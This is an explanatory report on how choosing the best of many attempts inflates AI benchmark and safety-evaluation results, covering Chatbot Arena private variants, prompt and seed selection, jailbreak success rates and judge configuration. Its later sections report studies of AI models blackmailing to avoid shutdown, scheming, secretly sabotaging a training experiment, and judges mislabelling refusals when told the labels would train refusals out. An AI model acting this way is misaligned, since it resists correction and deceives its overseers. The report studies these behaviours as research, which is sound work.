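To make searches of different lengths comparable, Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, proposed that researchers report the best score they would expect from any given number of tries, up to the number they made. They wrote about hyperparameters, the settings that control how a model is trained, but the method also works for prompts. Sort the scores from B tries so that v₁ is the lowest and v_B the highest. The expected best of n tries is then

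Σ vᵢ × [(i/B)^n − ((i − 1)/B)^n], summed over i from 1 to B.

The bracket is the chance that vᵢ is the highest of n scores drawn at random from the list, when the same score can come up more than once. Suppose that four prompts score 70, 71, 72 and 75. For n = 1 the formula gives their average, 72. For n = 2 the weights are 1/16, 3/16, 5/16 and 7/16, and the expected best is 73. Bajgar and colleagues had published a version of the same formula a year earlier. (Readers who look up the derivation may prefer the one in *Optimizer Benchmarking Needs to Account for Hyperparameter Tuning* (2019), which corrects inaccuracies in the original.)

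The resulting curve can show that which model is better depends on the number of tries. On a sentiment-classification task, Dodge and colleagues found that logistic regression, a simple statistical model, had the higher expected accuracy with fewer than 10 tries, while a neural network did better with more. If a paper reported only each model's best score after 50 tries, readers with enough compute for only five could not tell that they should expect higher accuracy from logistic regression. Dodge and colleagues also checked 50 papers from a 2018 conference on language processing, and none reported everything the group recommends.

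*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (Tang, Lee and colleagues, 2020) proved that the formula gives values that are too low on average, because it can draw the same score twice. An unbiased version averages the higher score over the six possible pairs of different prompts, which gives 73.3 in the example instead of 73. The paper also found that a common method for 95% confidence intervals around the curve captured the true value only about 70% of the time by n = 20. In a reply, *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues, 2021) accepted the bias but showed that the unbiased version varies more from sample to sample. In its tests, the unbiased version had larger errors overall and more often picked the wrong model as the better one. *Show Your Work with Confidence* (2023) supplied confidence bands with exact coverage.

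A more serious limitation for judging a headline result is that the formula estimates the best score on the same questions the developer used to choose which try to report, so the estimate includes the luck that raised that score. The formula can compare two companies at an equal number of tries, but it doesn't show what either would score on fresh data. It also assumes that the tries are independent random draws, which they aren't when an engineer adjusts a prompt after seeing each score.

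### Bonferroni, Šidák and similar attempts

The Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, works because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their separate chances. Ten tests at a threshold of 0.005 can't have more than a 5% chance of a false alarm between them, however they are related. The Šidák correction instead assumes independence and solves the false-alarm formula for the threshold that makes the total exactly α:

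threshold = 1 − (1 − α)^(1/k).

This gives 0.0051 for ten tests and 0.0019 for 27. The Bonferroni correction for 27 tests also rounds to 0.0019, and the choice between the two corrections almost never matters.

Both corrections are too strict when attempts are alike. If ten attempts are identical, either all of them give a false alarm or none does, so the total chance of a false alarm is 5% without any correction, and a threshold of 0.005 cuts it to 0.5%. Comparing every attempt with the same rival also makes the results more alike. If the rival's published score was low by chance, all ten leads over it are too large, and Yang and Chen show that the leads have a correlation of one half even when all the scores are independent. In their model, 27 related variants need the same threshold as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. The lead then has to exceed 2.3 to 2.8 standard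 errors in a one-sided test, compared with 2.9 under Bonferroni and 1.6 for a single attempt.

Overcorrecting makes real improvements more likely to fail the test. Suppose a prompt really is 5 points better than its rival, and the lead has a standard error of 2 points. The lead has about a 70% chance of passing the usual 0.05 threshold, but only a 30% chance after a Bonferroni correction for twenty attempts. A lead that passes Bonferroni for a generous count of attempts is good evidence, however similar the attempts were. If it fails, it may still pass a less strict correction once someone measures how often the attempts disagreed.

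## What has been measured in capability evaluations

Checking these formulas against practice requires the scores of the losing attempts, which developers rarely publish. Most of the evidence therefore comes from researchers who made many attempts themselves and calculated what a developer would have gained by reporting only the best one. The main exception is Chatbot Arena, where outsiders saw companies test many versions of a model before a release but did not see the scores.

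### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena ranks models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The operator, LMArena, converts the votes into scores. A model with a 100-point lead over another should win about 64% of their contests, and a model with a 10-point lead should win about 51%.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, reported that LMArena let some companies test several unreleased models and publish only the score of the one they preferred. From January to March 2025, they ran a script that visited the site and asked the anonymous models who had trained them. On the main leaderboard, they counted 27 unreleased models from Meta, 10 from Google, 7 from Amazon and none from academic labs. Meta's 27 appeared shortly before it released Llama 4, and it had another 16 on the leaderboard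 for image tasks. According to the paper's conference version, the company with 27 variants then made one model public, which ranked second.

The count is approximate because the script could not identify the makers of another 14 models, and some models whose responses identified them as Llama could have come from other companies, since anyone can build on Meta's models. LMArena did not dispute the count in its reply. The paper discloses that eight of its thirteen authors worked for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

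Singh and colleagues had no access to the private variants' scores, so they simulated the benefit of choosing among them. A summary in their paper puts the gain from testing 10 variants at about 100 points, while the main text puts the gain from 20 variants at about 50. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the 100 points came from a bell curve whose width the researchers had picked arbitrarily. LMArena's own analysis gave about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

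The two sides are closer than these numbers suggest, because they make different assumptions about the variants. If all the variants are equally good, their scores differ only because each gets a limited number of votes. In an appendix, Singh and colleagues give the standard error as roughly 347/√n Arena points for n votes, or 6.3 points for 3,000 votes. They estimate that the best of 50 identical variants would score 17.7 points too high, but their approximate formula overestimates the excess for 50 attempts. An exact calculation gives 14 points, not far from LMArena's 11. For 27 variants the excess is about 13 points, which would make a model appear able to win 52% of contests against an equally good one.

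The larger figures come from assuming that the variants differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of 50 is about 56 points above the average variant by the appendix's estimate, and 47 by the exact calculation. By the formula for real gains mixed with luck, 43 of those 47 points come from choosing a better variant and 4 from luck. *Feedback on Figure 7*, an unsigned technical note that defends the Arena, makes the same objection and adds that helping to find the best model is part of a benchmark's purpose. The note is right about selection inflation, but a rival that enters only one model has no variants to choose from. In another of Singh and colleagues' simulations, a weaker family of models overtakes a stronger one just by entering more variants.

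Singh and colleagues also tried this on the real leaderboard. They entered one model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice without telling LMArena that the entries were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap is within the expected noise, as LMArena pointed out. They then entered two versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B that had both done well in internal tests. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. If the margins of error are 95% intervals, two equally good models would differ by at least this much only about 3% of the time, so one version was probably better. But a single pair can't show how large such differences usually are.

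Unlike a fixed benchmark, the Arena keeps collecting votes after a release, and the luck that helped a variant win doesn't affect the new votes. LMArena argues that the inflation therefore disappears quickly, but the speed depends on whether the old votes stay in the score. If they do, a model chosen after 3,000 votes keeps 60% of its inflation after 2,000 more, so 13 extra points fall only to 8. LMArena promised that when more than ten models had been in testing at the same time, it would mark a model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

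LMArena first responded on social media that it publishes only the score of the model a company releases. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, objected that companies could still enter dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best, and that the hidden scores would have shown how good the companies are at building useful models. The ranked model was also not always the standard version. The news site The Decoder reported that Meta acknowledged entering a version of Llama 4 optimised for the Arena, and that the unoptimised version, Maverick, did significantly worse. More votes would not have closed that gap, because voters really did prefer the optimised version. The problem was that the score was for a version most users would never use.

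Private testing also gives developers visitors' prompts to train on. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard, a benchmark built to resemble the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. LMArena replied that ArenaHard has 500 fixed prompts and uses a language model as judge, so the result may not apply to human voters. If it does, the gain would come from adapting to the Arena's prompts, and new votes would not remove it while visitors kept asking similar things.

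### Prompts for embedding models

Researchers have compared the published scores of embedding models with the scores that other prompts would have given. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, which a search engine, for instance, can use to find other texts with a similar meaning. Many of these models take a short instruction along with the text. MTEB, a collection of benchmarks for embedding models, lets developers set the instruction for their own model.

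Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested six models on 11 MTEB tasks, including search, classification and clustering. They had three language models write prompts for each task, checked these by hand and removed near-duplicates, which left 38 to 45 prompts per task. Most of the models had published scores above the median for these prompts. But the three BGE models had published scores near the bottom of the range on several tasks, including one on the sentiment of tweets. It is unlikely that a developer who had searched for the best prompt would have kept such low scores.

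A reported score above the median across prompts is weak evidence that the developer searched for a good prompt. The better of two random prompts beats the median three times out of four, and the best of five does so 97% of the time, so a score above the median doesn't show how many prompts the developer tried. Developers may also pick a good prompt without testing any, because they know which instructions they used in training. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen compare the pattern of above-median scores to p-hacking but stress that it need not be deliberate.

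They also tested how much choosing prompts could change the ranking. On the published scores, bge-large ranked fifth of the six models. It rose to third when it got its best prompt on every task and its competitors' scores stayed the same. Any of the six, including the one that had ranked last, could come first if the others got their worst prompts. A developer can't choose its competitors' prompts on a public leaderboard, but it can when it runs its own comparison for an announcement.

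Kostiuk and Enevoldsen picked the best prompts using the same items they used to compute the new rankings, so some of these gains must be luck, though probably not much of the largest ones. The standard deviation of a model's score across prompts was typically 2 to 6% of its average, but for BGE models on some tasks it was 30 to 45%, which is far too much to be noise on a benchmark of reasonable size. The models had at most 0.6 billion parameters, and larger ones may be less sensitive to the prompt.

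### Prompts from automatic optimisers

Developers can also use software that writes prompts, scores them and keeps the best. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments on MMLU-Pro, luck added only 0.7 to 0.9 points to the winning prompt's score on average. The widest gap between a winning prompt and the reference value was 5.2 points, for random search on maths with the smallest budget. Even that gap was mostly real, since prompts chosen on half of the questions still scored 4.5 points above the reference on the other half.

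But a difference of less than a point was enough to change some conclusions. Zhang and colleagues tested whether tuning beat the default prompt in 176 cases (11 models, four budgets, two subjects and two search methods). The winning prompt's score led to the same conclusion as the reference value in 109 cases. Scoring the chosen prompt on the other half of the questions raised this to 135, so removing the luck changed the conclusion in at least 26 cases, or 15%. In one of these, Mistral v0.3 on maths, the default prompt scored 16.9% and the winning prompt 17.6%, but prompts chosen on one half of the questions averaged 16.7% on the other half.

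Not all of the other disagreements are false claims. Yi-1.5, also on maths, scored 19.6% with the default prompt and 21.4% with the winning one. Zhang and colleagues count this apparent gain as an error because their reference value was 19.3%, below the default's score. But the chosen prompts averaged 21.1% on questions not used to choose them, so tuning probably did help. The reference mostly reflects the average shortlisted prompt, which can be worse than the default even when the best one is better. The repeated-split method they recommend agreed with the reference in 167 cases, as expected, because it was designed to estimate that reference.

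Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, found a case in which luck could explain the whole gain from picking the best of many prompts. They studied worst-group accuracy, a classifier's accuracy on the group of people or texts it handles worst. On CivilComments, a set of online comments sorted by the identities they mention, they compared 36 prompts with their starting prompt. Optimisers wrote 25 of the 36, and the other 11 changed only how strictly the model should treat doubtful comments. The best of the 36 raised worst-group accuracy by 1.9 points.

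To estimate the gain that luck alone would produce, they drew 4,000 random resamples of the test comments and scored every prompt on each one. They subtracted each prompt's actual gain from its gain in the resample, so that no prompt had any real advantage. The largest remainder from each resample averaged 2.7 points, so the best of 36 useless prompts would typically have looked better than the best prompt they found. Because every prompt is scored on the same resampled comments, the calculation accounts for similarities between prompts.

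The same study also found real improvements. On MultiNLI, a test of whether one sentence contradicts another, the best gain was larger than chance would explain. On toxic comments in six languages, worst-group accuracy hid a real improvement. One prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, the worst language at the start, by 6.1 points. German then became the worst language, so worst-group accuracy rose by only 2.4 points, which was not significant.

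Gains that passed the test for luck did not carry over to other models. Four prompts significantly helped the group that had started out worst on Gemma 3 12B, the model used to optimise them. None of these gains held on GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-235B, and two of the prompts did significant harm on at least one of those models. Luck in the original search could explain the lost gains but not the significant harm, so the prompts were probably tuned to Gemma specifically.

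### Seeds and checkpoints

If a developer reruns the same model on the same questions with different random seeds, every attempt has the same long-run score, and any difference between their scores is luck. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) reran nine small models with 20 seeds on three sets of maths problems. One set, AIME'24, comes from an American school competition and has only 30 problems, so each correct answer is worth 3.3 points. With 30 independent problems, the long-run standard deviation between runs is at most 9.1 points, so the top of the paper's stated range, 5 to 15 points, can't be right for AIME'24. The paper's main results, from ten seeds per model, go no higher than 8.9. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, most models varied by less than 2 points.

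Reporting only the best of several runs could raise a developer's AIME'24 score a lot. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B averaged 28.7% on this benchmark, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points across runs, so the best of ten runs would score about 36% on average. Of the nine versions of this model that Hochlehnert and colleagues tested after other teams had trained them further, only two averaged more than that. On MATH500, reporting the best of ten runs would add about half a point.

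Some published gains disappeared when Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the models under uniform conditions. OpenRS's developers had reported improvements of 10 to 15% over a DeepSeek model on several benchmarks, but OpenRS showed no significant improvement in the new tests. Other gains held up. DeepScaleR averaged 37.0% on AIME'24, 8.3 points above the same DeepSeek model. OpenThinker, which was trained on a stronger model's worked solutions, scored 30.5%, compared with 12.3% for its starting model.

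Lucky runs probably don't explain what happened to OpenRS, because its makers had averaged 32 answers per problem, according to Hochlehnert and colleagues. Averaging that many would cut a standard deviation of 6 points to about 1. Differences in set-up are a likelier cause. Changing the temperature moved some models' average scores by up to 15 points, and changing the computer cluster moved them by up to 8. Switching evaluation programs lowered one model's AIME'24 score from 22.2% to 17.7% but left another's unchanged. A developer who tried several set-ups and kept the best could gain several points, but the new tests can't show whether anyone did.

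Developers can also inflate a result by choosing which checkpoint to report. Wang compared two training runs of a coding model on SWE-bench Verified. With one score per checkpoint, the gap between the runs was 1.7 standard errors. Averaging each question's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5 standard errors. Much of the change in score from one checkpoint to the next was therefore prediction noise, and a developer who reports the highest-scoring checkpoint reports some of that noise as progress. Wang's estimates imply that, for a model that solves about half of the tasks, the best of five equally good checkpoints would score about 1.8 points too high.

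Averaging also makes small real gains easier to detect. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a model that solves half needs a lead of about 11 points over another model to reach significance if the analyst treats their scores as unrelated. Wang calculates that 2 to 4 points are enough if the analyst compares the models problem by problem and averages many answers to each problem.

### Competitions with a hidden final test

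*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs et al., 2019) examined more than a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build the most accurate model for a given set of data. Teams could submit many times and see their scores on a public ranking, but the organisers decided the final ranking on separate data that they used only once. If the teams had adapted their models to the data behind the public ranking, their scores should have fallen on the final data. The study found little evidence that they fell by much.

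This result is consistent with the others if the tests were large. With 5,000 items and 85% accuracy, the best of 27 similar attempts gains only about 0.6 percentage points. Kaggle teams also had reason to distrust a lucky score, because only the final ranking counted. A company that announces a score on a public benchmark usually faces no such final test. The study is good evidence that not every heavily used benchmark is worthless, but it is weak evidence about a test with 30 problems.

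Hochlehnert and colleagues used the 2025 edition of AIME to test models whose makers had reported results on the 2024 edition. DeepScaleR gained 8.0 points on the new problems. But LIMR, a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, scored 10.0 points above its starting model on AIME'24 and 0.9 points below it on AIME'25. Oat-Zero, another version, gained 7.3 points on the old problems and 0.1 on the new ones. These are averages of ten runs, so lucky runs can't be the main reason LIMR and Oat-Zero did worse on the new problems.

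Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting. The developers may have used AIME'24 to choose training methods or checkpoints, or its problems may have leaked into the training data. The 2025 problems may also have been too hard for these models to show any improvement. The starting model's score fell from 20.7% to 8.7%, which is consistent with either leakage or harder problems. Thirty new problems are too few to measure the gains precisely.

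### Large, small and unmeasured effects

The table compares the estimated effect of luck with the real differences that the same choice can produce. The figures for runs, checkpoints and Arena variants are calculated from measured noise and assume that all attempts are equally good.

| Choice | Test | Luck in the best score | Real differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best of 10 runs | AIME'24, 30 problems | About 7 points | None |
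| Best of 10 runs | MATH500, 500 problems | About 0.5 points | None |
| Best of 5 checkpoints | SWE-bench Verified, 500 tasks | About 1.8 points | Not measured |
| Best prompt from a search | MMLU-Pro | 0.7 to 0.9 points | 0.1 to 2.3 points above the reference |
| Best of 36 prompts | CivilComments, worst group | 2.7 points | None detected |
| Best of 27 variants | Chatbot Arena, 3,000 votes each | About 13 Arena points | Probably larger than the luck |

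Luck is a serious problem on very small tests and for measures that depend on one small group. On tests with several hundred items it adds a point or two, which matters only when the claimed lead is similarly small. Changing the prompt, the temperature or the model can move scores much further. Those gains are often real for anyone who uses the same set-up, and the main risk is that readers expect them with other set-ups.

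The largest gap in the evidence is in what developers do. Apart from the Arena counts, none of these studies observed how many attempts a company made before an announcement, and none had the scores that a company left out. Reruns by outsiders, such as Epoch AI's checks of self-reported scores, can show that a published score is too high but not how many attempts produced it. None of the studies measured how much companies gain by choosing which benchmarks to mention, which could make a model look better than its rivals even if every published score were correct.

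## Why selection in safety evaluations can push results either way

Nearly everyone who announces a capability score wants it to be high, but people who publish safety evaluations want different results. These evaluations measure how often a model does something it shouldn't, such as helping with a dangerous request. A developer launching a model wants a low harm rate, the share of test requests that get a harmful response. Red teams, which look for failures, and researchers with a paper to publish get more attention for a striking failure. In research on jailbreaks, which are inputs that get round a model's safety training, researchers proposing a new attack want a high success rate, while those proposing a new defence want a low one.

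Selecting one result from many can make a model look either safer or more harmful than it is. Suppose that a model responds harmfully to 1% of a certain kind of request in the long run, and that an evaluator tests it ten times, with 100 fresh requests each time. Each run has a 37% chance of containing no harmful responses, so there is a 99% chance that at least one of the ten will show a harm rate of 0%. There is also a 56% chance that at least one will show 3% or more. Even if every response is scored correctly, a developer could report a run with a rate of 0% and a critic could report one with a rate of 3% or more.

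Safety tests are often small, so reporting only the highest or lowest of several runs can shift the result substantially. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026), in *Position: LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, point out that the common sets of harmful requests mostly contain 100 to 500 items, and researchers often use only part of a set, sometimes as few as 40. If an attack has a long-run success rate of 50% and is run ten independent times on 50 requests, the highest success rate would average 61% and the lowest 39%. Beyer and colleagues also ran one published attack on one model with several reasonable versions of the software, and its success rate varied from 71% to 85%.

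Developers can also choose the measure. A model that refuses everything has a harm rate of zero but is useless. Beyer and colleagues found that papers on defences rarely report how often the defended model refuses harmless requests.

### The average rate and the worst case

A safety evaluation may need to measure either the average harm rate or the worst case. A company that wants to know how many harmful responses ordinary use will produce needs the average rate, which is the chance of a harmful response in one try. Picking an extreme run biases that estimate, just as it biases a capability score. A company worried about a determined attacker needs to know the worst behaviour that somebody can get from the model with a stated amount of effort. The evaluator should then measure the maximum, because an average would hide the danger. The maximum depends on the effort, so the evaluator has to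 report that too.

The formula for the chance of at least one false alarm in many tests also gives the chance of at least one success in many independent tries. If each try succeeds 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 10% for ten tries and 63% for 100. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calculates that it reaches 98% for 392 tries. The model is equally dangerous per request in all three cases.

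The number 392 comes from a published comparison in which a new jailbreak method succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. The new method had 392 responses to each request to choose from. The older method ran a long search of its own but submitted only one response to the judge. The two success rates therefore measure different things, and the gap between them can't show which method is better.

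Models with the same average rate of harmful responses can also have very different worst cases. Suppose the average is 1%. If every request has a 1% chance of a harmful response, 100 tries per request will produce at least one for about 63% of requests. But if the model always complies with one request in a hundred and never with the others, 100 tries will still succeed on only 1%. Chouldechova and colleagues saw a milder version of this in two Llama 2 models. The success rate stayed near 20% across most sampling settings when they counted one response per request. When they counted a request as a success if any of 49 responses was harmful, the rate rose with temperature, because more requests had a small chance of success instead of almost none.

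Chouldechova and colleagues also checked whether elaborate jailbreaks do better than repeating the original question. An earlier study had tested 17 methods with about 50 tries each, and the best had succeeded on 88% of requests against Llama 2 7B. Its baseline of 31% came from asking each question only once. When Chouldechova and colleagues asked the same unaltered questions 50 times, they succeeded on 83%. Most of the best method's apparent advantage over the baseline therefore came from the number of tries. The remaining five-point difference isn't reliable, because their judge was not identical to the earlier study's.

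More tries also give the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and its errors are independent, 100 tries will produce at least one false alarm for 63% of requests, even if every response is harmless. Beyer and colleagues therefore recommend checking successes by hand when an attack gets many tries.

### Choosing the judge

In most safety benchmarks the judge is a language model, and the wording of its instructions can matter more than the differences between the models it judges. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang (2026) collected one response from each of six models to each of the 400 requests in HarmBench, a public safety benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged every response with each of 12 prompts. The prompts all defined harm in the same way, but they differed in whether they asked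 for a verdict on each claim or a single overall verdict, and in whether they gave the judge the role of a safety expert. Zhang wrote three wordings for each of the four combinations.

DeepSeek V3's harm rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, although its responses never changed. GPT-4.1's ranged only from 3.2% to 5.2%. The average range across the six models was 13.4 points. Rewording a prompt without changing its design could move a model's rate by 10.8 points on average. For DeepSeek V3, differences between wordings of the same design account for about four fifths of the variance among the 12 results. One of the three wordings was consistently stricter, putting DeepSeek V3 above 33% in every design, while the other two never put it above 32%.

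The choice of prompt affected rankings less than rates. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harm rate with all 12 prompts. Zhang reports that the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the prompt in 84% of random resamples of the requests. But in the original results, Sonnet had the lower rate with nine prompts and tied with one, and GLM-5's rate was lower by 1.8 and 0.2 points with the other two. Someone who wanted GLM-5 to look safer could still report the results from just one of those two prompts.

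Most of the disagreement concerned copyright, where people can reasonably differ about whether a response does any harm. The harm rate for the 100 copyright requests varied by 39.6 points between prompts, but by no more than 5.4 points in any other category. For chemical and biological requests it varied by 4.3 points, which is small in absolute terms but large relative to an average of 5.5%.

If a developer picked the most lenient of the 12 prompts, a test on fresh data would not expose the choice, because the prompt would be about as lenient with new requests. Zhang's experiment also cannot show the right answer, because no people labelled the responses.

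A judge can also favour one model over another without anyone choosing it for that reason. Chouldechova and colleagues express the measured harm rate as

measured rate = (h × true rate) + (f × (1 − true rate)),

where h is the share of harmful responses that the judge catches and f is the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. In their example, two models respond harmfully half of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of each model's responses. Yet the measured rates are 60% and 46%, because the judge makes more false alarms with one model and misses more harm with the other.

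Beyer and colleagues found a real case in a paper by Guan and colleagues, which compared OpenAI's o1 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 313 harmful requests. According to an automatic judge, o1 responded safely to about 87.5% of them and Claude to 78.9%, a difference with a p-value of 0.004. With human labels, the figures were 92% and 90%, and the p-value was 0.38. The main text reported the automatic result, which showed a clear lead for o1, while the human result, in which most of that lead disappeared, appeared in an appendix. The p-values are rough, because Beyer and colleagues had to read the automatic scores off a chart and their test ignores that both models answered the same requests. They also accept that larger internal tests support Guan and colleagues' overall conclusion.

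A single sentence in the prompt about how labels will be used can change the labels a judge gives. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, showed judges 18 transcripts in which a model had refused an instruction, and asked whether the model had complied. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 86% of calls when told that "non-compliant" transcripts would be used to train such refusals out of future models, and in 17% when told the opposite. The researchers had picked refusals on subjects that Claude models tend to treat as morally important, so judges probably make this error far less often in routine work.

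### Refusals that change between runs

A developer could also keep the judge fixed and run the same test again. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave each of 876 harmful requests to four small open models 20 times per model, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled every response as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of requests received more than one label. Counting refusals and partial answers as the same label reduces the average share across models from 25% to 11%.

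For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen compared the label of a single response with the most common label among all 20 responses to the same request. Across the four temperatures, the two differed about 7.5% of the time (7.6% in one passage). When the comparison used only responses at the same temperature, they differed 1.3% of the time at temperature 0 and 9.7% at temperature 1. Some of the instability also comes from the judge. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 gave the same response word for word with all five seeds at temperature 0, but the judge still gave mixed labels for nine of them.

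Errors on individual requests partly cancel in the total. If about 10% of labels are wrong and the errors are independent, the harm rate on 876 requests will typically vary by a percentage point or less between runs, and the lowest of ten runs will be at most about 1.5 points below the average. A developer therefore gains little from rerunning a large test and reporting the best run. With only 100 requests, the lowest of ten runs could be 4 or 5 points below the average.

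A red team looking for one bad response gains much more. Larsen found 454 combinations of model and request, 13% of the total, that produced full compliance at least once. For half of these, the expected number of tries before the first compliance was two or fewer. But selection lowers this figure, because the 454 leave out most of the rare failures, which would take far more than two tries to find. A request with a 1% chance of compliance, for example, would produce it at least once in 20 tries only 18% of the time.

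Developers and red teams can even favor the same setting. Full compliance was rarest at temperature 1, at 3.0%, perhaps because the responses were less coherent, but labels also varied most there. A developer could cite the low average at that temperature, while a red team might find that repeated attempts helped most there.

### The dispute over anecdotes

Research on scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend, has drawn the sharpest criticism for selective reporting. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. The ape researchers publicised the most impressive signs, such as the chimpanzee Washoe signing "water bird" on seeing a swan, without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance. The psychologist Herb Terrace then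 documented every interaction with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without realising it.

Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute see the same weakness in a story about GPT-4, which reportedly deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots. A researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model, and the prompts are not public. They also criticize studies that lack controls. In one, models gave wrong answers after researchers had told them to, which any model that follows instructions would do. They praise another study for comparing two nearly identical conditions that differed in whether the model had reason to expect retraining.

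Defenders of this research reply that one real instance proves that a behaviour is possible. *Contrived evaluations are useful evaluations*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that such tests aim to show that a behaviour exists and what brings it out, even if finding it takes hundreds of prompts. Summerfield and colleagues answer that a single case may be an accident. A tennis player who wrongly calls one serve out may be cheating or mistaken, and only a pattern of such calls can show which.

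The defenders are right that one counterexample refutes a company's claim that its model never does something, provided that the judge didn't misread the response and the researcher didn't prompt the behaviour. But the counterexample doesn't show how common the behaviour is. One bad response in ten comparable tries is consistent with a long-run rate anywhere from 0.3% to 45%, and one in a thousand with a rate from 0.003% to 0.6%. Readers can't estimate the rate without knowing the number of tries.

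Anthropic's 2025 study *Agentic misalignment* shows how a result of this kind becomes a headline. The researchers put models in fictional companies where they could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down. *Fortune*'s headline was "Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate" (Nolan, 2025). The 96% was the highest rate among the models, in a scenario designed to test their limits. Anthropic wrote in the study that it knew of no real cases and that its exact scenarios were unlikely to occur.

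Lynch, one of the researchers, also disclosed how much searching he did, which is rare. In a remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, he said that he had gone through hundreds of prompts to get Claude to blackmail someone, and that the same prompts then worked on every other leading model. Because of this search, Claude's blackmail rate is a poor guide to its ordinary behaviour. But he didn't choose the prompts based on the other models' responses, so a lucky search can't explain why those models blackmailed people too.

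Average and selected rates of scheming can differ greatly. Hopman, Elstner and colleagues, in *Understanding when and why agents scheme*, tested several models in four realistic settings and found almost no scheming. The exception was Gemini 3 Pro, which schemed in 3% of runs in one setting. Adding text that encouraged it to act independently and pursue goals raised this rate to 91%. Adding different text, taken from a commercial product, gave a rate of 59%, which fell to 7% when the researchers removed a single tool. A reader who saw only the 3% or only the 91% would be misled about how the model behaves.

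Some researchers now design their studies to account for this problem. *SchemeArena* (2026) tests separately whether models scheme on their own and whether they can scheme when given guidance. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) argues that experiments can't establish how common scheming is in practice, so it collects incidents from real use instead.

In 2026, Lynch and colleagues were still searching for striking failures, but they also reported failure rates. In one scenario, a model that has objected to a training experiment gets an opportunity to interfere with it. They ran this scenario 20 times on each of 12 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the experiment in 11 runs (95% interval 34% to 74%), Kimi K2.6 took one covert action, and the other ten models took none. The researchers warn against reading this as a ranking, because they developed the scenario mainly on Gemini 3.1 Pro and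 Claude Opus 4.5, and a different version might have produced failures in other models. Even without that problem, no failures in 20 runs is consistent with a long-run rate of up to 16%.

The LessWrong post suggests measuring how long people take to produce a bad behaviour, so that readers know how much effort the worst case took instead of having only an anecdote. Knowing the effort would also help readers judge a developer's claim that its testers found nothing. If the testers made 100 independent tries without producing the behaviour, its long-run rate is probably below about 3%, but readers can't work out such a limit unless the developer reports the number of tries.

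## How a p-value plot is drawn and read

Readers who don't know how many attempts a developer made can still examine the results it published. Some critics of epidemiology claim that a simple graph, the p-value plot, can reveal selective reporting from published results alone. Two statisticians in Norway devised the plot for a different purpose, to estimate how many of a large set of null hypotheses are true.

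### Many hypotheses at once

Schweder and Spjøtvoll (1982), in *Plots of P-values to evaluate many tests simultaneously*, wrote for researchers who run dozens of tests, often on the same data. Because p-values spread evenly when a null hypothesis is true, a fraction 1 − p of the true nulls will have p-values above any value p. Tests of real differences mostly give small p-values, so they add little to the count of large ones. If T₀ is the number of true nulls, then

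number of p-values above p ≈ T₀ × (1 − p),

as long as p is not too small. Schweder and Spjøtvoll put 1 − p on the horizontal axis and the number of p-values above p on the vertical axis. On the left, where the p-values are large, the points should follow a straight line with slope T₀. On the right, the real differences join the count and the points rise above the line.

Suppose a researcher runs 100 tests and gets 40 p-values above 0.5. Half of the true nulls should be in that range, so about 40/0.5 = 80 of the tests have true nulls and about 20 concern real differences. The 80 true nulls should also produce about four p-values below 0.05. If the researcher has 22 p-values below 0.05, about 18 of them probably reflect real differences.

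The estimate of 80 has a standard error of about 9 if the tests are independent. Counting the p-values above 0.2 instead would halve the standard error, but it would also include more real differences with middling p-values. Robinson, a data scientist, explains the same idea with a histogram in which the true nulls form a flat layer across the whole range and real effects add a peak near zero. The height of the layer on the right shows how many nulls there are.

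In one of Schweder and Spjøtvoll's examples, an experiment has 17 group averages, which make 136 pairs to compare. A line fitted by eye to the p-value plot has a slope of about 25, giving an estimate of about 25 pairs that are really equal. But 34 pairs had p-values above 0.05, and the strictest standard method found no significant difference for 69. Schweder and Spjøtvoll concluded that the standard methods were missing real differences, and suggested a Bonferroni correction for 25 tests instead of 136, which would let researchers report more differences as significant.

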